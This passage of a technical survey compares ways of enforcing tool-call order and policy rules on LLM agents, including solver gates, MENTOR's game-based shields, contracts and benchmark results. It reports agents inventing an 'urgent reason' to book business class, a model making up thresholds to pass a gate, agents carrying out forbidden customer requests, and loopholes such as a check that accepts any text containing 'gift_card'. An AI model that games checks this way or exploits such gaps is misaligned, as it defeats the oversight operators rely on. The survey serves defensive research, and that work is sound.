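The proof covers each step of a run in order. AGENT-C releases a call only after the solver has confirmed that the rules can still hold. Adding the tool's result to the trace cannot by itself break a rule, because the rules may refer only to results of earlier calls. The safe end marker requires one more confirmation from the solver. As with the simple refund gate, none of these steps depends on the model.

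The theorem has several assumptions:

- **The rules do not contradict each other.** If no run can satisfy all of them, AGENT-C rejects every call.
- **No other process changes the data the tools use.** A clerk might refund an order by hand just after AGENT-C has looked it up. The agent would then pay the customer a second time.
- **The run did not end in an error.** The theorem does not cover a run that stops with a receipt outstanding. Each released call in that run still passed the solver, so it cannot contain an unapproved payment.
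- **The solver and the lookup functions are correct.** A function that reports the wrong payment method leads to a wrong verdict. A solver timeout is less dangerous, because the algorithm releases a call only after a positive answer.

During the run, "complies" also means only that a compliant continuation exists, and the solver may choose favourable tool results to find one. Suppose the shop splits its payment tool into one that reserves money and one that pays it out. Every reservation must lead to a payout, and every payout must come after an approving check. AGENT-C would let the agent reserve the money before the check, because the check might approve the refund. If the check returns "not eligible", the money stays reserved and the run can end only in an error. The developer can prevent this by adding another `Before` rule that requires the check before the reservation.

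### The written rule and its intention

The main objection to all of these guarantees is that they cover the rule as written, which may differ from what the shop wants. For example, Kamath and colleagues use a retail policy that allows a refund to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. They encode the gift card condition as a test of whether the payment argument contains the text "gift_card". An invented card number containing that text would pass, even though the customer has no such card. The refund tool may well reject the number, but the compliance theorem holds either way.

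A rule can also be too strict. The same policy lets customers identify themselves by email address or by name and ZIP code, but the example rule that Kamath and colleagues print accepts only an email lookup. By itself, that rule would block a customer who had properly identified themselves by name and ZIP code.

A model can also satisfy a correctly encoded rule without serving its purpose. The scientific platform in *Research-Native by Construction* once required a numerical threshold for every hypothesis, so that researchers could tell when the evidence had refuted it. For a historical question with nothing to measure, the model made up thresholds of 20 and 30 years, and the gate accepted them. A refund shop would have the same problem if `check_refund` approved any request whose "reason" field was filled in. The platform's developers then required a source for each threshold, which brings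 the rule closer to its purpose, but someone still has to judge whether the source supports the number.

The objection limits what a proof can establish, but enforcement is still useful. A developer can read a written rule, test it on old traces and correct it once for all future runs, whereas a model may interpret a prompt differently from one run to the next. The gap between text and purpose is also small for the shop's main rule, because the shop wants to ensure almost nothing beyond an approving check for the same order. The gap is wider for policies such as "refund damaged items", where somebody has to decide what counts as damage.

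### How MENTOR finds the next permitted call

A gate that checks one proposed call at a time can reject a wrong call without identifying a right one. Anand and colleagues saw agents stall for this reason. In one task, a user asked for a business-class flight without giving the urgent reason that the travel rules required. A rule-based guard correctly blocked the booking but did not suggest economy class, and some runs ended without any booking. In another task, a guard based on a language model blocked dozens of calls in a row. Its input included the calls that had run but not the ones it had blocked, so it kept returning the same explanation, which was sometimes wrong.

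MENTOR, Anand and colleagues' system, works out useful next steps before the agent starts. It first turns a written manual into temporal logic rules, which cover the order of calls and the duties the agent must complete, and conditions that limit the calls' arguments.

MENTOR then turns the temporal rules into a game in which the agent picks a call and the environment returns the result. Each position in the game records what the rules still require, so two histories that leave the same requirements can share a position. A call that breaks a rule leads to a losing position, from which no compliant run is possible. Ending the run leads to a winning position only if no duty remains.

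At each position, MENTOR marks a call as unsafe if it breaks a rule at once or makes a later violation unavoidable, and as progressing if it brings the agent closer to completing its duties. Suppose the refund agent must follow the full sequence of steps, must not make a second payment, and must end each request with either a payment or a check that found the order ineligible. The marks would then be as follows.

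| Position | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing done | `get_order`, `check_refund`, `issue_refund`, end | `find_customer` |
| Customer found | `check_refund`, `issue_refund`, end | `get_order` |
| Order opened | `issue_refund`, end | `check_refund` |
| Refund approved | End | `issue_refund` |
| Order ineligible | `issue_refund` | End |
| Refund paid | `issue_refund` | End |

If the model first calls `issue_refund`, MENTOR can direct it to `find_customer`. Katta's library would direct it to `check_refund`, which the harness would also refuse. MENTOR avoids the two extra refusals because it has already computed a path from each position to a permitted end.

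It can do this only because the rules include a duty. Under precedence rules alone, an agent that does nothing complies, and no call counts as progress. AGENT-C's solver also has to check whether a compliant continuation exists, but AGENT-C uses only the yes-or-no answer and does not pass a continuation to the model.

MENTOR allows calls with neither mark, and adds a reminder of what remains to be done. For example, after opening the order, the agent may open it again or look up the delivery status. The agent can therefore still take harmless steps that a fixed script would rule out.

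The marks in the game apply to tool names, so MENTOR checks arguments separately. If a call has a forbidden argument, MENTOR uses Z3 to find a permitted value. In the travel example, it suggests the same booking in economy class. For a refund to the wrong account, it could suggest the same payment to the original card.

### Changing the prompt or the probabilities

MENTOR can deliver its verdicts in two ways. The prompt shield adds text to the conversation. When it blocks a call, it quotes the relevant part of the manual and suggests another call, for example:

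```
Blocked issue_refund(order_id="A17").
Rule: Check every refund before paying it.
First: find_customer(email="ana@example.com")
```

This works with any model that can read tool results, but the agent's progress still depends on the model following the advice, which small models often fail to do. Anand and colleagues found that the prompt shield sometimes did little for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 because the model repeated blocked calls despite the suggestions.

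The token shield acts while the model is writing the call. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token it might write next. The shield sets the probability of forbidden tokens to zero and raises that of tokens that belong to a progressing call:

```
new p(token) = 0                    if the token is masked
               p(token) + η · b     if the token is boosted
               p(token)             otherwise
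```

It then rescales the results to add up to 1. The number η sets the strength of the boost, and Anand and colleagues used 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and grows with each step where the agent does not make the progressing call.

Suppose the agent has opened the order and is about to write a tool name. The model gives the token "issue" a probability of 0.7, "check" 0.2 and "get" 0.1. The shield masks "issue" and raises "check" to 0.7. Rescaling then gives "check" a probability of 0.875 and "get" 0.125. If the agent looks up the delivery status instead, b rises to 2. If the model then produces the same initial probabilities, the probability of "check" becomes 0.923.

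The shield masks a token only if every tool name that could follow is unsafe. For example, after the agent finds the customer, `get_order` is progressing but `get_delivery_status` is unsafe, because it needs an order. Masking "get" would rule out both tools, so the shield masks nothing until the names diverge.

Masking alone does not guarantee a permitted call, because the shield restricts each argument separately and two values that are fine individually can form a forbidden pair. If the check has approved $20 for one order and $200 for another, the shield allows both order numbers and both amounts, so the model could pair the first order with $200. MENTOR therefore tests the completed call before it runs.

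The token shield also requires access to the model's probabilities, so it does not work with most commercial models. Developers have to adapt it to each model's tokenizer and tool-call format. Anand and colleagues warn that a mismatch can make the model produce unexpected text.

### Errors in translation and labelling

In MENTOR, one language model, the translator, turns the manual into rules. A second model reads the manual, invents sample traces and labels each one as compliant or not. An ordinary program compares these labels with the results of applying the rules and returns any disagreements to the translator, which can revise the rules or contest the label. A third model settles disputes. The process ends when the rules and labels agree, or after a fixed number of rounds.

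Anand and colleagues state that agreement does not prove that the rules are right. The models read the same manual and may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way, and the sample traces cannot cover every case. The quality of the translator matters too. In one test domain, replacing Claude Opus 5 with Claude Sonnet as the translator cut an agent's rate of consistent success from 64% to 34%. Anand and colleagues point out that human experts also find it hard to write rules in temporal logic.

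Kamath and colleagues also tried automatic translation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write AGENT-C rules for the retail policy, and an agent with these rules did as well as one with handwritten rules, although the generated rules tended to contain superfluous checks. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one policy and one small agent model. AgentLTL users write rules directly in terms of tool calls, so they don't need to translate a manual. Elkoussy and Perez say that in practice domain experts would have to write the rules, and that they have not studied how mistakes in the rules would affect the results.

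MENTOR uses another language model, the labeler, while the agent runs. Before the first call, the labeler turns the user's request into structured data, such as an order number and a reason for the refund. When a tool returns ordinary prose, the labeler assigns it one label from a short list, or none. For example, if `check_refund` returned a paragraph, the labeler would decide whether it meant "approved" or "not eligible".

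The rest of the system assumes that label is correct. If the labeler marks "we would normally approve this" as an approval, the game moves to the wrong position and MENTOR recommends a payment that it should block. A shop can avoid this risk by having `check_refund` return a fixed code. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that the labeler makes the shield less predictable. In one domain, consistent success was below 10% with untrained open-weight labelers and at least 60% with commercial models and with a small model trained for the task. In another, the choice of labeler made little difference.

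MENTOR also does not check what an agent writes to people, and Anand and colleagues do not consider it suitable for tasks that require conversation. A refund agent that has to ask customers for missing details would need an extended version of MENTOR.

### Contracts and conflicting rules

ContrAgent addresses some of these problems by examining the rules before they go into use. It can use a language model to draft rules from a policy document, and it then translates each formula back into plain language so that a person can compare it with the policy. A reviewer who cannot read temporal logic could notice, for example, that a rule accepts any text containing "gift_card".

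Xiao and colleagues write each rule as a contract with an assumption and a guarantee. For a refund agent, the assumption might be that the policy service supplies valid authorization data, and the guarantee that the agent pays refunds only within the authorized limit. If the service fails, the report lists a broken assumption rather than an agent error. During a run, ContrAgent can block an event that would permanently violate the assumption or the guarantee. It can also withhold a bad tool result from the model, but this does not undo what the tool has done.

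ContrAgent keeps a formula that describes what the rules still require and updates it after each event, rather than running a solver on the trace for each call, so the computation per check does not grow with the length of the run. However, it recognizes a permanent violation only when the formula simplifies to "false", which can happen later than the call that made the violation unavoidable. For example, the remaining requirements might be to send a receipt at some point and to send no more messages. These contradict each other, but a simple update rule may not reduce the formula to "false" until the agent tries to send something.

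Before deployment, ContrAgent also tests whether all contracts can apply and be satisfied together. If they cannot, it searches for the smallest groups of rules that conflict. This check would find the kind of contradictory rule set that makes AGENT-C reject every call.

A set of rules can pass the test and still prevent the agent from doing its job. Suppose one rule requires `get_delivery_status` before `check_refund`, and another requires `check_refund` before `get_delivery_status`. Neither tool can run, so no customer can get a refund. The two rules are still consistent, because a run that uses neither tool satisfies both. The test detects the conflict only if the shop adds the duty to run a check on every request. Katta plans to add a direct search for such cycles to the prerequisite library. The search would catch this mistake at startup even without that duty.

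## Experiments on agents that are only told the order

How often agents break an order that exists only in the prompt depends heavily on the model and the procedure. In December 2025, Kamath and colleagues reported that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied with a shop's whole policy in 93% of ordinary retail tasks. In July 2026, Elkoussy and Perez reported that seven models passed between 11% and 69% of the checks on the overall sequence of calls in artificial procedures. The results differ partly because the studies counted different things as violations.

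### Seven models and twelve procedures

Elkoussy and Perez built their benchmark from twelve procedure templates, such as loops, branches and lists whose items each need processing. In one of the simplest, the agent calls `tool_a` on 1, 2, 3 and so on. It adds each result to a total, doubling odd results first, and stops when the total reaches a target. If the target is 10 and the first two calls return 2 and 5, the total is 2 + 10 = 12, so the agent stops and answers 12.

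The tools have meaningless names and do fixed integer arithmetic. The prompt describes the whole procedure in words, including all the numbers. A program carries out the same procedure to get the correct answer and a reference trace, and derives the rules from that trace. Each of the 12 templates has five difficulty levels, with reference traces of 2 to 50 calls. Each model made six attempts per template and level, for a total of 360 runs per model. In the baseline setting nothing blocked a call, and the program scored each trace after the run.

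The rules fall into six types, four of which appear below. The global sequence check tests whether the required calls appear in the full prescribed order, allowing extra calls in between. The pair check compares two calls at a time.

| Model (July 2026) | Global sequence | Pair order | Choice of branch | Number of calls | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 68.6% | 80.5% | 86.2% | 88.9% | 43.3% |
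| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.2% | 76.2% | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 45.0% | 60.3% | 98.6% | 93.2% | 82.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 29.2% | 48.9% | 100% | 94.3% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.3% | 31.2% | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 11.9% | 24.9% | 65.2% | 86.4% | 55.6% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 11.1% | 14.4% | 86.9% | 87.2% | 32.5% |

Every model does worst on global sequence rules. Most are far better at choosing branches and making the right number of calls.

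The sequence check is also the strictest, because one misplaced call can fail a procedure of any length. An agent that placed each of 20 steps correctly with probability 0.95, independently, would pass only 36% of the time. But strictness cannot explain the whole result, because the pair check needs only two calls in the right order, and every model still does second-worst on it.

### Correct answers from the wrong sequence

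DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 15.3% of its sequence checks and still answered correctly in 94.4% of runs. Both can be true because many steps in these procedures do not use each other's results. In one template, the agent fetches a list, sends even numbers to `tool_b` and odd numbers to `tool_c`, and adds up the results with `tool_d`. Suppose the list is 8, 5, 2:

```
Prescribed: tool_a_list, tool_b(8,0), tool_c(5), tool_b(2,0), tool_d
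Agent:      tool_a_list, tool_b(8,0), tool_b(2,0), tool_c(5), tool_d
```

The three middle calls return 11, 16 and 11 in either order, so the total is 38 both times. The agent chooses every branch correctly and leaves nothing out, but it fails the sequence check.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's other scores fit this pattern. It passed 95.0% of the checks on the number of calls and 96.1% of those on exact arguments, so it seems to have made most of the required calls correctly but in a different order. If it had usually skipped steps, it would have failed many more of the count checks.

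Elkoussy and Perez suggest that models often batch calls, requesting several in one reply when the procedure asks for one after another, but they did not count how often this happened. In the example, the agent knows all three numbers after the first call and could request the next three calls together. It is unclear when a batch breaks the paper's rules. The formal definition gives every call its own position, so a batch listed in the right order would pass. But the discussion mentions "step-boundary ordering", which suggests that calls in the same reply do not count as ordered. In that case, some of the failures are harmless parallel calls.

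A rule set derived from a single reference trace does not distinguish harmless reordering from harmful reordering. When handling refunds, an agent that opens two of a customer's orders in one reply saves time and harms nobody, but one that requests `check_refund` and `issue_refund` together may pay before it has the result of the check. The 15.3% figure therefore shows that DeepSeek-V4-Pro often departs from a written sequence, but not that it would pay 85% of refunds unchecked.

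Models can also follow the procedure well and still give wrong answers. Qwen3-Next-80B had the best sequence score but answered fewer than half of the tasks correctly. On one template, Gemma-4-26B had an average compliance score of 96.5% but gave the right answer in 6.7% of runs. Across the 84 combinations of model and template, the correlation between compliance and correct answers was 0.60. A developer who tests only final answers or only the procedure will therefore miss many failures of the other kind.

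Synthetic tools never time out or return ambiguous text, and calling them in the wrong order has no consequences outside the test. Their names also don't indicate where they belong in a procedure, whereas a model can probably guess that `issue_refund` comes late. Elkoussy and Perez leave open whether their rates would hold for real tools.

### Customer-service agents with a written policy

Kamath and colleagues used more realistic tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays a customer. The agent's prompt contains the company's policy. The benchmark has 115 ordinary tasks for retail and 50 for airlines. For each set, they added 17 adversarial tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. The table gives the share of tasks in which an agent without a guard complied with the whole policy.

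| Model (December 2025) | Retail, ordinary | Airline, ordinary | Retail, adversarial | Airline, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 23.5% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 35.3% | 70.6% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.4% | 30.7% | 60.4% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 34.7% | 52.9% | 62.1% |

The paper's headline compliance rates are 77.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 83.7% for GPT-5 and an average of 37.79% for the three open-weight Qwen models. These rates match the averages across all four task sets, weighted by the number of tasks in each. Claude's 77.4%, for example, is 154 compliant tasks out of 199. GPT-5's lead over Claude comes almost entirely from the adversarial tasks, since the two models were within two percentage points of each other on the ordinary ones.

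These percentages cover all policy violations, including violations of rules about payment methods, so they only set an upper limit on the rate of ordering errors. In ordinary retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke an ordering rule in at most 7% of cases. The violations that Kamath and colleagues saw in the two commercial models included opening another customer's details, which a proper identity check should prevent, and trying to send a refund to a different payment method, which is unrelated to the order of tool calls.

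The Qwen models complied with the rules more often when the customer was hostile. But the adversarial conversations were shorter, and an agent that makes fewer calls has fewer chances to break a rule, so this probably doesn't mean that the models resist pressure well. Kamath and colleagues also counted how often the agent carried out the forbidden request itself. Qwen3-14B did so in 22.9% of the adversarial retail tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 29.4%.

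An earlier benchmark, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025; later renamed SOPBench), tested more directly whether agents check before they act. Each procedure was written both in the agent's prompt and as a program that served as the answer key. The benchmark's 663 tasks cover a bank, a motor vehicle office, a library, a healthcare provider and an online market. For example, an agent may schedule a driving test only after verifying that the user is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test.

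An agent passes a task if it never takes an action whose conditions are unmet, leaves the database in the same state as the program does, and makes every required check before the action that depends on it. Because of the last requirement, an agent that schedules the test without looking up the user's age fails the task, even if the user happens to be 30 and the database entry is right.

In March 2025, GPT-4o passed 69.1% of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.2% and Llama 3.1 70B 31.1%. Li and colleagues tested reasoning models only on the healthcare tasks, because of the cost. Of these models, OpenAI's o1 passed 91.5% and DeepSeek-R1 only 54.7%, while GPT-4o passed 73.9% of the same tasks. When users tried to persuade the agent to break its rules, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate in healthcare fell to about 25%. These models are now out of date, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same weakness nine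 months later.

### Longer manuals and more rules

A real policy usually contains many rules besides the order of calls. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks with an average of seven types of rule each, such as limits on tool calls and requirements for the final answer. Some tasks also require calls in a certain order. For example, one prompt requires the agent to call a tool that identifies philosophers before a tool that looks up historical figures.

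A checker rejects violations during these runs, so the measure closest to prompt-only behaviour is the share of tasks that a model solves without any violations. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 had the highest share, 18.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 14.8%, both with extended reasoning switched on. Newer models have since replaced both, so current agents may do better.

The numbers are low because the measure is strict. Every model broke at least one rule in more than half of the tasks, but a model can do that while obeying most of its rules. A model that obeyed each of seven rules with probability 0.9, independently, would break at least one in 52% of tasks (1 − 0.9⁷).

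CCTU's results also give little sign that order was the main difficulty. Violations were most common for resource limits and for the form and content of the final answer. Sequential dependencies occur only in tasks whose steps build on each other, and those tasks were not consistently harder. With reasoning on, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 23.3% of the plain multi-step tasks and 10.0% of the single-step ones without a violation, while GPT-5.2 solved 20.7% and 24.7%.

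*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, May 2026) tested six models on 285 tasks governed by procedural manuals of up to 16,644 words. It ran each task five times, and no model reached very high compliance. Of 10,895 failed checks, 76% failed because a required call, or a call that an ordering rule refers to, was missing. A call with the wrong arguments could also count as missing.

Agents in this benchmark mostly failed by leaving out required calls, whereas DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually made the required calls in a different order. The prompts may explain the difference, since Elkoussy and Perez spell out every step, while an agent with a manual has to work out which steps apply to its case. Omission is the more serious problem for a refund shop, because an agent that skips `check_refund` may pay without any verdict.

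Anand and colleagues also found that weaker models often wrote prematurely, meaning they called a tool that changes data before any tool that reads it. Qwen3.6 never did this in the airline and retail tasks, and it was the best model in both. Anand and colleagues consider it plausible that its developers trained it to read first, but they did not test this.

The problem persisted in October 2026, when the same group published MENTOR. In the travel-booking tasks, Anand and colleagues saw some unguarded agents invent an "urgent reason" so that they could book business class, while others never booked anything.

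### A simpler instruction

To follow a tool-calling order, a model must track which calls have already run, but models also disobey instructions that don't require this. Microsoft's *Using Codes to Increase Adherence to Prompts*, a February 2026 developer blog post, describes an agent whose prompt told it to request exactly nine results from a search tool every time. GPT-4o-mini did so in 68.4% of 1,135 calls. The developers saw similar problems in several OpenAI models up to GPT-5-mini, but they report a rate only for GPT-4o-mini.

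The developers then replaced the number with a code word. The prompt told the agent to send "dinosaur", which the search service translated into nine results. The agent obeyed in all 1,135 calls, and the developers report no failures in dozens of later experiments. They think a model adjusts a number when it understands the number's purpose, because it tries to be helpful, but has no reason to adjust a meaningless word.

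That explanation is plausible but incomplete. The agent also had no other code word to choose from, whereas it could easily think of another number. The developers did not test a code such as "top-k=9", which would have shown whether meaning makes the difference. Either way, they recommend leaving the setting out of the agent's tool so that the model cannot change it.

If a small model fails to follow such a simple instruction in almost a third of calls, "always run check_refund first" may not work either, even though it is short and clear. The code-word trick is also hard to apply to that instruction, because a code can stand for a fixed value, but whether an agent may call `issue_refund` depends on what has already happened in the run.

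### Why agents depart from the order

**Sensitivity to wording** has the most direct evidence, although it comes from a different kind of instruction. Microsoft's developers compared two prompts over more than a thousand calls each and found a gap of more than 30 percentage points. Elkoussy and Perez compared two prompts on questions about code repositories. The stricter prompt told the agent to state only what it had read in the files and otherwise say it did not know. With it, Qwen3.5-397B opened about seven more files per run, but the share of answers that were both correct and fully supported rose only from 0.0% to 0.3%. Most of the additional supported answers were refusals, which count as supported because they contain no claims to verify. Wording changes what agents do, but neither experiment shows which wording makes a model keep to an order.

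Elkoussy and Perez attribute disorder mainly to models relying on memory. They argue that when the procedure becomes demanding to follow, a model falls back on what it learned in training and skips or batches calls. Their evidence is the correct but unsupported answers to the repository questions. If they are right, agents should do better on popular repositories, which appear more often in training data.

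In the main text, Elkoussy and Perez write that correct answers fall from 52.0% to 24.0% as repositories become less popular, but an appendix table assigns the 52.0% to the least popular repositories. The table's labels appear to be reversed, judging by the number of runs. Three models each answered ten questions twice per repository, for a total of 60 runs per repository. The row with 52.0% has 300 runs, which matches the five repositories that the appendix lists as highly popular. Even if the main text is right, the fall may not be due to popularity, because the repositories also differ in size and complexity, as Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge.

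Memory is also a weak explanation for the results on the arithmetic benchmark, because a model cannot remember the results of invented tools called `tool_a` and `tool_b`, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro made most of the required calls anyway. Shortcuts may explain why agents skip a lookup, but not why they make all the right calls in the wrong order.

The evidence on how **long contexts** affect compliance is indirect and mixed. In the arithmetic benchmark, the easiest procedures take about 3 to 10 calls and the hardest up to 50, but compliance typically changed by less than five percentage points between difficulty levels. In MANTRA, all six models found the airline, retail and telecom tasks hardest, although these had shorter manuals and fewer tools. Anand and colleagues attribute this to tools that are harder to use. CCTU's prompts average 4,754 tokens but also contain many rules, so its low scores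 may be due to length, the number of rules, or both. None of these studies isolated the effect of length by adding irrelevant text while keeping the procedure the same.

Pressure from users is a better-supported explanation for the failures than memory or length. Li and colleagues compared the same kinds of tasks with and without persuasion, and Kamath and colleagues found a large drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when the customer wanted something forbidden. But pressure cannot explain failures in the arithmetic procedures, where nobody asks the agent to break a rule.

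### Training a model to follow procedures

Besides writing an order in the prompt or enforcing it in code, a developer can train the model to follow procedures. Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 300 short tasks. The model made 16 attempts at each task, and each attempt earned a reward:

R = 0.5 · C + 0.25 · A + 0.25 · e^(−d)

C is the compliance score, a weighted share of the rules that the trace satisfies. A is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format and 0 otherwise. d is the distance between the agent's trace and the reference trace. A missing, extra or wrong tool call adds 1 to d, and a correct tool with wrong arguments adds 0.5. An agent that made one extra call and got the arguments of another wrong would have d = 1.5, and e^(−1.5) is about 0.22. Training makes the model more likely to act as it did in its higher-scoring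 attempts. Because the reward gives partial credit, the model can learn even from tasks it never completes.

| Test tasks (July 2026) | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained patterns, new values | 56.4% | 85.0% | 4.8% | 67.5% |
| Unseen patterns | 62.8% | 80.3% | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Unseen tool names | 64.7% | 77.2% | 23.1% | 61.5% |
| Full benchmark | 56.2% | 77.5% | 13.4% | 57.2% |

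On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls per run also fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The untrained model had been repeating calls without making progress.

Elkoussy and Perez take the gains on unseen patterns and names as a sign that the model learned to follow procedures rather than memorizing particular ones. The gains on renamed tools support this, since a model that had memorized a sequence of names would have failed there. The unseen patterns are weaker evidence because they were a simple loop and a series of branches, and the training tasks contained other loops and branches. Each of these two tests had only 39 tasks, and Elkoussy and Perez trained only one small model. Half of the reward came from correct answers and closeness to the reference trace, so the compliance score may not account for all of the gains.

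Training also made some results worse. On one pattern with nested loops, correct answers fell from six of seven tasks (85.7%) to one (14.3%). Elkoussy and Perez explain that the untrained model had passed with very short traces that skipped the loops, while the trained model attempted them and failed. On another pattern, which filters a list before processing it, compliance fell from 70.7% to 50.5%.

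Training, like a prompt, affects only what the model proposes, so even good training does not enforce the order. If training got a refund agent to run the check before 99.9% of its payments, the shop would still make about 100 unchecked payments in 100,000 refunds.

A rate measured on ordinary customers is also a poor predictor of the rate with dishonest ones, as Claude Sonnet 4.5's adversarial results show, and the shop would have to measure the rate again whenever it changed the model. Training, like a good prompt, is useful alongside a gate because it reduces the number of calls the gate refuses.

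## Experiments that add a validator

Experiments with validators have to measure both how many violations the validator prevents and how many tasks the agent still completes, because a validator could prevent every violation by refusing every call. In tests of the same agent with and without a validator, the validator usually reduces violations. It may increase or decrease the number of completed tasks, depending on whether the rules are correct and what the agent receives after a refusal.

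### Warnings that a model can override

Elkoussy and Perez reran their seven models on the arithmetic procedures with two kinds of enforcement. Block-and-warn refuses a violating call only the first time. Soft-block ends the run after three violations of the same rule. The table gives the average compliance scores.

| Model (July 2026) | No enforcement | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
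| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Block-and-warn helped five of the seven models and slightly hurt the two that had scored highest without it. The average score across all seven rose from 0.764 to 0.855, but the share of correct answers rose by only 1.9 percentage points.

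Soft-block averaged 0.747, slightly worse than no enforcement. Elkoussy and Perez write that it was the worst setting for four models, but their table shows this for only three (Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6). They attribute the low scores to runs that ended before the model could recover. When the harness stops a run partway, the score counts every required call that has not yet happened as a violation, even though a run that stops before an unchecked payment costs a shop no money.

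Block-and-warn lets a repeated call through, so the model can override it. Models rarely repeated a blocked call, so the warning usually worked in these tests. But nobody in the tests wanted the rule broken. A customer who wants a refund has a reason to ask the agent to try again, and the second attempt would succeed. The results show how well models respond to correction, but they don't show the effect of a validator that also blocks repeated calls.

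### Full compliance and completed tasks

AGENT-C, the solver-based system of Kamath and colleagues, is binding. With it, every model complied with the policy in 100% of tasks, including the adversarial ones. This result follows almost directly from the system's compliance theorem, so utility is more informative. They define utility as the share of tasks that the agent completes while obeying the whole policy. The table covers the ordinary customer-service tasks.

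| Agent (December 2025) | Retail: complied | Retail: complied and completed | Airline: complied | Airline: complied and completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| with AGENT-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| with AGENT-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| with DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
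| with AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| with AGENT-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Kamath and colleagues report that overall utility rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Average utility on the ordinary tasks in the table is lower, but it rose by a similar amount, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Claude and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

Preventing a violation often did not lead to a completed task. On the airline tasks, AGENT-C raised Claude's compliance by 30 percentage points but its utility by only 1.5 points. In most of the runs that AGENT-C kept within the policy, the agent still did not complete the customer's request. Utility can also rise without the agent finishing more tasks, because it doesn't count tasks finished by breaking a rule.

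DynaGuard is a language model that checks each proposed call against the written policy. On the retail tasks, it doubled Qwen3-32B's compliance but cut its utility by more than half. It also allowed some serious violations, including the cancellation of another person's reservation.

AgentSpec checks calls against rules written in code, and it did better than DynaGuard on both outcomes. With Qwen3-32B, its utility was higher than AGENT-C's by one or two of the 50 airline tasks, but the agent still broke the policy in about a fifth of the airline tasks. Kamath and colleagues wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves, so a team with more experience of AgentSpec might have obtained better results.

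### Violations that raise no error

A validator can also raise the number of completed tasks by preventing mistakes that the agent would never notice. Suppose `issue_refund` accepts any existing order number. If the agent refunds an order that does not qualify, the tool reports success, the agent tells the customer that the refund went through, and the shop's records are wrong. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) call this a silent policy violation in *Reason Less, Verify More*. It can happen wherever a tool checks that a call is well formed but the policy is stated only in the prompt.

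The study used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. The benchmark's cancellation tool cancels any existing reservation, even when the fare rules forbid it. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failed tasks, the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error. Retrying only after errors would have missed all of these failures.

Reddy and colleagues then put four gates in front of the tools that change data. Each gate is a short function that reads the database and the proposed call, then either allows the call or rejects it with a reason. One checks whether a reservation is eligible for cancellation, one checks baggage charges, and one blocks changes to the number of passengers. The fourth requires the agent to read a record before writing to it.

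With the gates, GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs in each condition, five per task. The share of tasks that the agent got right in all five runs rose from 8.0% to 26.0%. Five runs per task is few, so Reddy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 runs per task and new random seeds. The success rate rose from 30.8% to 43.1%, almost the same gain.

The gain came mostly from the 26 tasks where a gate refused at least one call. Success on these tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, a difference that could be chance. This is good evidence that the gates caused the improvement. One task shows why a better prompt may not have the same effect. A customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the policy forbids. The model had the rule but accepted the customer's claim, while the gate looked up the reservation.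 Runs with the gates succeeded 16 times out of 16, and runs without them succeeded at most once in 16.

Reddy and colleagues audited each gate by comparing every refusal with the benchmark's reference solution. The audit makes the result less encouraging for rules about order.

| Gate | Refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 |
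| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. The read-before-write gate, the one that enforces an order of calls, was wrong in 20 of 90 refusals, and success went up slightly when Reddy and colleagues removed it. The experiment therefore supports checking an irreversible action against the facts, but offers little support for a general rule about the order of calls.

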